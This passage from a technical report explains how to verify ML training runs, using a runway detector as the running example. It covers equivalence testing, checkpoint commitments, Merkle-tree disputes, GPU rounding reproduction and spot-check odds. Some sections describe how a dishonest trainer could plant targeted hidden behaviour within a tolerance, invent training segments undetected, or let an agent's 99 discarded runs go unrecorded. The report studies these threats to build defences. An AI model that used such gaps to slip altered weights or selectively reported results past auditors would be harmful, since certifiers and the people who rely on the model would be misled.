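Testing each condition separately takes many images. With 4,000 test images, only 20 would show a wet runway at night, and each would change the measured error rate for that condition by five points. By Jordan's approximation, a detector with a 10% error rate in that condition needs about 500 such images to reduce the test-set noise to one point. The team would have to collect 100,000 images to get 500 at their natural frequency, so it would probably fly extra approaches on wet nights or use a simulator.

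Testing more conditions also produces more false alarms. If a pipeline must pass an equivalence test in each of 20 conditions, the risk of accepting one that differs unacceptably in any condition stays at or below 5%. But an unchanged pipeline with an independent 95% chance of passing each test will pass all 20 only 36% of the time.

Measuring disagreement directly takes less work because it needs no labels. The team can run both detectors on 100,000 unlabelled frames from recorded flights and have people check only the frames where the marked runways clearly differ, perhaps 2,000 of them. It can find the normal level of disagreement by comparing detectors from the old machines with each other, then repeat the comparison with mixed pairs, one detector from each type of machine. If the old pairs disagree on 2% of frames and the mixed pairs on 4%, the new machines have affected the detectors.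 The method cannot find runways that both detectors miss.

The team could also judge the pipeline by its worst run instead of its average. This takes many runs, because the worst of a few is a poor guide to how bad later runs could be. After five runs, the chance that the next will be worse than all of them is one in six. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of future runs will do no worse than the worst so far, the team needs 59 runs, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. On one machine, that takes about five hours if each run takes five minutes, and about two months if each takes a day.

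Deterministic training is another option, and Zhuang and colleagues consider it critical for safety. In their tests on ten common image networks, it took 1% to 111% more GPU time. When training is deterministic, a rerun with the same seed repeats the approved detector's mistakes, so the team still needs the per-condition tests to find them.

### How climate modellers test changed code

For years, climate modellers have had to decide whether a program that no longer gives identical results is still the same model. They used to check changes by comparing outputs bit for bit. But a new compiler, a new computer or an algebraically equivalent formula can break the match, and because the simulated weather is chaotic, a rounding difference soon grows. When the outputs differed, developers of the Community Earth System Model typically simulated 400 years with each version and had climate scientists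 compare the results.

A statistical test, first presented in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015), replaced much of this work. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, describe a faster version:

1. Developers run the accepted model many times, changing the initial temperatures by a tiny amount, around 10⁻¹⁴, each time. These runs form the reference ensemble.
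2. They stop each run after 4.5 simulated hours and average every output over the globe.
3. They combine related outputs into a smaller set of uncorrelated components. Heavy rain and a cloudless sky may each be normal, for example, but the combination is not.
4. They run the changed code three times. A component fails in a run if it lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the ensemble's average.
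5. The changed code fails the test if at least three components each fail in two or more of the runs.

The developers choose the number of standard deviations so that the accepted model rarely fails when tested against itself. A failure shows that the two versions differ but not which is right, and the new one may model the physics more accurately.

Averages can hide changes here too. In an ocean model, some changes altered where things happened but not how much, and their effect disappeared when averaged over the globe. For the atmosphere, Price-Broncucia and colleagues found it hard to make a realistic change that didn't show up in the averages.

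*Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2026) improves a similar test for E3SM, another American model. Every night, the existing test compares 30 simulations from the latest code with 30 from the accepted version. Each simulation covers 14 months, and the test discards the first two. It then compares the two distributions of annual averages for each of 120 outputs, using the largest-gap measure. The same measure could also compare the accuracies of two sets of runway detectors. The latest code fails if more than 13 outputs differ significantly. This rule gave false alarms about 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, and could miss a change that affected a few outputs very strongly.

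Their new rule sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and fails the code if, for any i,

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i / m

With 120 outputs, a single p-value below about 0.0004 is enough. The rule produced fewer false alarms and generally detected smaller changes.

Both E3SM rules accept new code when there is no significant difference, but as with the runway detectors, this is not evidence of equivalence. Kelleher and Mahajan address this partly by changing physical settings in the model by known amounts and measuring how often the test detects the change. The runway team could do the same by removing some training images and checking that its test detects the change. The climate tests are also weak at detecting changes in rare events. In earlier work that Kelleher and Mahajan cite, ensembles of about 60 simulations often showed no significant difference in extreme temperature and rainfall even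 when the averages had clearly changed.

For the runway detector, the team could train 30 copies from each approved baseline and record their accuracy in every operating condition. After a library upgrade, it would train three more and check whether they fall within the usual range. It could save time by comparing only the first few hundred training steps, as the climate modellers do with their short simulations, but it would miss any change that takes effect late in training.

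A passing result would support treating the upgraded pipeline as the same pipeline, but any new detector chosen for flight would still need its own safety tests.

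## Checking a training run in parts

Comparing finished detectors shows whether they behave alike, but not how a developer produced them. Rerunning the whole training would show that but can take days, so an assessor can check the run in parts instead. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the training and commits to them, meaning that any later change to one can be detected. The assessor chooses some of the segments between checkpoints, recomputes them, and compares each result with the next saved checkpoint.

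Let c₀, c₁, …, cₙ be the checkpoints, each a complete saved state of the run. Segment i is correct if

F(cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = cᵢ

where F is the declared calculation for one segment and xᵢ is its input: the batches of data and any outside change, such as a new learning rate from an agent. If c₀ is the declared starting point, every segment is correct, and cₙ contains the delivered weights, then the whole run is correct. Each segment starts from a saved checkpoint, so rounding differences cannot build up from one segment to the next. The method goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which developers log checkpoints to prove that they did the training.

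### Committing to the checkpoints

With a Merkle tree, the developer can send the assessor one hash instead of a hash of every checkpoint. The developer hashes each checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any checkpoint changes the root.

Suppose the runway detector's final training run takes 20,000 steps, with a checkpoint every two steps. The tree for these 10,000 checkpoints has 14 levels, because 2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Its root is 32 bytes. To prove later that a checkpoint belongs to the tree, the team sends the checkpoint and the 14 neighbouring hashes that the assessor needs to recalculate the root. The hashes total less than 500 bytes.

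### Finding the first disagreement

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) use such a tree to settle disputes between a company that trains a model and an auditor who doubts the result:

1. The trainer trains the model and builds a tree from its checkpoints.
2. The auditor repeats the training with the same data, settings and random numbers, and builds a second tree.
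3. If the roots match, the two runs agree at every checkpoint.
4. If the roots differ, the two sides compare the hashes one level down. If the left-hand hashes differ, the first disagreement is in the earlier half of the run. Otherwise, it is in the later half.
5. They repeat this at each level. For 10,000 checkpoints, about 14 rounds lead to two neighbouring checkpoints, where the runs agree on the first but not on the second.
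6. A judge recomputes only the segment between them to see who is right.

The auditor still repeats the whole run, while the judge repeats only a small part of it. For the runway detector, an independent laboratory could be the auditor and the aviation authority could be the judge. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

*Verde* describes a way to reduce the judge's work further. Two companies train the same model, each saving N checkpoints. If their results differ, they find the first checkpoint that differs, rerun the interval before it with N new checkpoints, and continue until they reach a single step. In total, each repeats a share of the run equal to

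1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

or about 5% for 20 checkpoints and 1% for 100. They then compare hashes of every operation within that step, so the judge has to recompute only one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The judge will accept the correct result if at least one company is honest. If both submit the same false result, there is no dispute to settle.

### Copying the trainer's rounding

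Comparing hashes works only if honest runs agree exactly, but different GPUs round differently. A team can prevent these mismatches with a deterministic library built for several kinds of hardware. Srivastava and colleagues instead have both sides calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. This removes most of the differences between GPUs, which are in the extra digits.

Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when a value lies almost halfway between two rounded numbers. Suppose both round to two decimal places. The trainer's GPU gives 0.12501, which rounds to 0.13, and the auditor's gives 0.12499, which rounds to 0.12. To resolve the mismatch, the trainer logs "up", and the auditor follows the log and uses 0.13.

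The auditor cannot copy every rounding direction, though. If the trainer has 0.13001 and the auditor has 0.12999, both values round to 0.13, the trainer's down and the auditor's up. If the auditor copied the trainer's direction, it would get 0.12. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values near the halfway point and marks the rest "ignore".

With this log, training gave identical weights on every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types, both for ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. With the same seed, PyTorch produced the same random numbers on five GPU types only in batches of up to 40,960, so the researchers generated longer lists in pieces.

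The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as one without rounding or logging, and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log took up 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. At that rate, training ResNet-50 for 100 passes through its 50,000 images, in batches of 64, would produce about 7.5 terabytes of logs. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged directions per step, but the trainer cannot tell in advance which ones.

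The method could fail in theory because, as *Verde* points out, the differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay in the extra digits. A dishonest trainer could also choose which way to round near-halfway values, and so pick from a set of slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a small risk. In their tests, changing the GPU moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, compared with 133 for changing the order of the data. They leave a full analysis to future work.

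### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) present a method that does not require the trainer to keep a log or change the GPU's programs. They worked out how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply small blocks of numbers, handle addition and rounding, and wrote a simulator that does the same on an ordinary CPU.

NVIDIA doesn't fully document this arithmetic, so the researchers inferred it from carefully chosen sums. In one test, a Tensor Core adds 1, −1 and a tiny number 2⁻ᶜ. The exact answer is 2⁻ᶜ, but the hardware first lines the tiny number up with the 1 and drops any digits beyond its internal precision. Ampere GPUs keep 2⁻²⁴ but turn 2⁻²⁵ into zero. The next data-centre generation, Hopper, keeps one more binary digit. Other tests showed that Ampere adds the running total and the first eight products, then the other eight, while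 Hopper adds all 16 at once. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number.

The simulators matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 by 16 matrices. Simulating one product of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. An A100 GPU running at its rated speed could compute the same product in about half a millisecond, so the simulation is roughly 100,000 times slower. At that ratio, repeating a five-minute training run would take almost a year, and repeating a thousandth of it would take about eight hours. The real ratio is probably lower because GPUs seldom reach their rated speed in training, but a simulator this slow is still practical only for segments of a run.

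*Hawkeye* is not yet ready for the runway detector. It covers matrix multiplication on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but not convolutions, which most image networks use, or attention. Badash and colleagues have not built it into a complete model or tested it on distributed training. The assessor must also know which GPU the team used, and the team must still avoid operations that add numbers in the order they arrive, since a simulator can't determine that order.

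Related work fills some of these gaps. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) covers more NVIDIA generations, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the approach to another manufacturer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes an emulator that reproduced a forward pass through a four-billion-parameter language model bit for bit, including attention. The emulator would also have to reproduce the backward pass and the weight update to check training.

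### How many segments to recompute

Suppose the runway team saves a checkpoint every 20 steps, which gives 1,000 segments, and 10 of them are false. An assessor who recomputes 100 segments at random has about a 90% chance of missing any particular false one. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 65%. In general, if m of n segments are false and the assessor recomputes k, the chance of catching at least one is

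1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/n)ᵐ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from n.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one by recomputing 100 | Segments to recompute for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 29 |

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a developer who skipped much of the training, but poor at finding a single altered segment. If altering one segment is enough to plant hidden behaviour, the assessor has to recompute nearly the whole run.

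*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested spot checks on networks with up to 500,000 parameters, recomputing ten segments per run. When the last 10% of a run was invented, 31% to 49% of the runs passed, depending on the type of network; the simple formula gives 35%. No run passed when half of it was invented.

These odds hold only if the developer cannot predict which segments will be selected. The assessor should draw the segments only after receiving the commitment to the whole run. If the assessor announces selections during training, the developer knows after the last one that it can invent the remaining steps without being caught. The assessor can also add segments of particular interest, such as the one where an agent changed the learning rate, but these should not replace the random ones.

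The assessor must also check that each segment ends at the checkpoint where the next begins, and that the final checkpoint contains the delivered weights. Otherwise, a developer could present genuine segments from one run and deliver the model from another. These checks only require comparing hashes, so the assessor can do them for all 1,000 segments.

### Exact matches and tolerances

If the arithmetic is repeatable, the assessor can demand an exact match and reject a segment over a single different bit. Otherwise, the assessor has to allow a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues accept a segment if

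‖ŵᵢ − wᵢ‖ / ‖ŵᵢ − wᵢ₋₁‖ < δ

where wᵢ₋₁ and wᵢ are the committed weights at the start and end of the segment and ŵᵢ is the assessor's result. The ratio is close to 0 for an honest segment. It is 1 if the developer skipped the segment and submitted the same weights twice. They set δ from the rounding differences in the assessor's own training run, and for one image network it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One partly invented segment passed because 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, which gave a ratio of 0.58 against a limit of 0.65.

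A tolerance that accepts every rounding difference in an honest run also accepts any other change of the same size, including bugs such as the one at ByteDance that at first barely changed the loss. Deliberate changes are more worrying, because they can all push the weights in the same direction. If 1,000 segments are each off by δ, the total is typically about 32δ (√1,000 × δ) when the directions are random, but 1,000δ when they are all the same. Differences don't simply add up in real training, but a tolerance that looks harmless for one segment may still allow a harmful change over a whole run.

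Longer segments make the problem worse, because honest runs drift further apart and the tolerance has to be wider. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a dishonest trainer could change a model's answers to chosen inputs while staying within a tolerance on the weights. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the manipulation never worked with segments of one step, but it worked in 31% of cases with 400 steps and in every case with 2,000. Such manipulation barely changed ordinary test results. In a separate experiment without a tolerance check, all ten targeted changes to an image network succeeded, but its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

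*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights, with limits based on honest runs on ten types of GPU. No tested attack succeeded, even with segments of 2,000 steps. The limits have to balance missed attacks against false alarms. The original limits rejected up to 0.43% of honest steps. At that highest rate, an assessor who checked 100 steps would wrongly reject an honest developer 35% of the time, if false alarms were independent. Su and colleagues therefore tripled the limits for practical use. Even then, limits calibrated on one data set rejected 1.1% of honest segments on another.

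The evidence for *OVIG* is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks the researchers tried. Badash and colleagues object more generally that nobody has proved that small numerical differences are safe if someone exploits them. For a certified model, exact matching is better if the team can arrange it. A tolerance is a reasonable fallback if the assessor has different GPUs and cannot simulate the original ones.

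### What a successful check proves

If every segment matches exactly and the chain is complete, the delivered weights came from the declared code, data, settings and starting point. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) defines the aim of training verification similarly. A spot check supports a weaker claim. If the assessor checks 100 of 1,000 segments at random and all of them pass, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 29 of the 1,000 are false.

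The record of batches can also help show that no test image was used in training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a certificate that lets an assessor check whether an example was in the training data. The runway team could use one to show that it kept the certification images separate from the training data. But a search for exact copies would miss another frame from the same landing, so the assessor would still need to know which images came from which flight.

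Like a full rerun, the check doesn't show whether the labels are right, why the team chose this architecture, or how many runs the team discarded. Nguyen and colleagues keep a permanent record of every run a developer submits for checking, but let the developer experiment beforehand without recording anything. If an agent tries 100 scripts and the team submits only the best, the record has one entry, and only the agent's own log shows the other 99.

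### Costs for one model, a large model and a search

Storage is manageable for a small certified model. The runway detector has 40 million four-byte weights, and a common optimiser keeps two more numbers per weight, so a checkpoint takes up 480 MB and 1,000 checkpoints take up 480 GB. But if training takes five minutes, the assessor might as well repeat all of it and get stronger evidence. Checking in parts makes sense once a run takes days. If the check allows a tolerance, it can take longer than a full rerun. The procedure in *SciCheck* took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining, mainly because the assessor first trains a reference model. Recomputing the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

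Storing 1,000 such checkpoints of a language model with eight billion parameters would take 96 terabytes. Liu and Sharma instead take a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay about 1% of the updates during training. In their main tests, on two GPUs and with models of up to two billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. However, the checking program runs on the trainer's own machine, so the result is reliable only if the trainer can't tamper with the program.

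In *OVIG*, checking added an estimated 14.3% to the computation when five assessors each checked 5% of the segments. That estimate is for fine-tuning only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, with an optimiser that stores no extra numbers. Checking in parts therefore seems practical for fine-tuning and for training models of a few billion parameters, but these experiments do not show how much computation it would add on thousands of GPUs.

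With cryptographic proofs, the assessor would not have to recompute anything. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a developer can combine proofs of every training step into one certificate. But *Verde* estimates that producing such proofs takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, and Liu and Sharma still consider them too slow for most practical uses.

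In a search of 100 five-minute runs, the team can treat each run as one segment and save no intermediate checkpoints. The harness commits to the script, data, final weights and score of each run before the next one starts. If training is repeatable, the assessor can rerun ten randomly chosen runs in 50 minutes. If five of the 100 logged scores are false, this check has a 42% chance of catching at least one. When each run takes many hours, saving checkpoints for the winning run and recomputing some of its segments is more practical.

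Committing to a run takes so little storage that the team can also commit to the runs it discards. A hundred 32-byte hashes take up 3.2 kilobytes, and the assessor can count them to get a minimum number of attempts.
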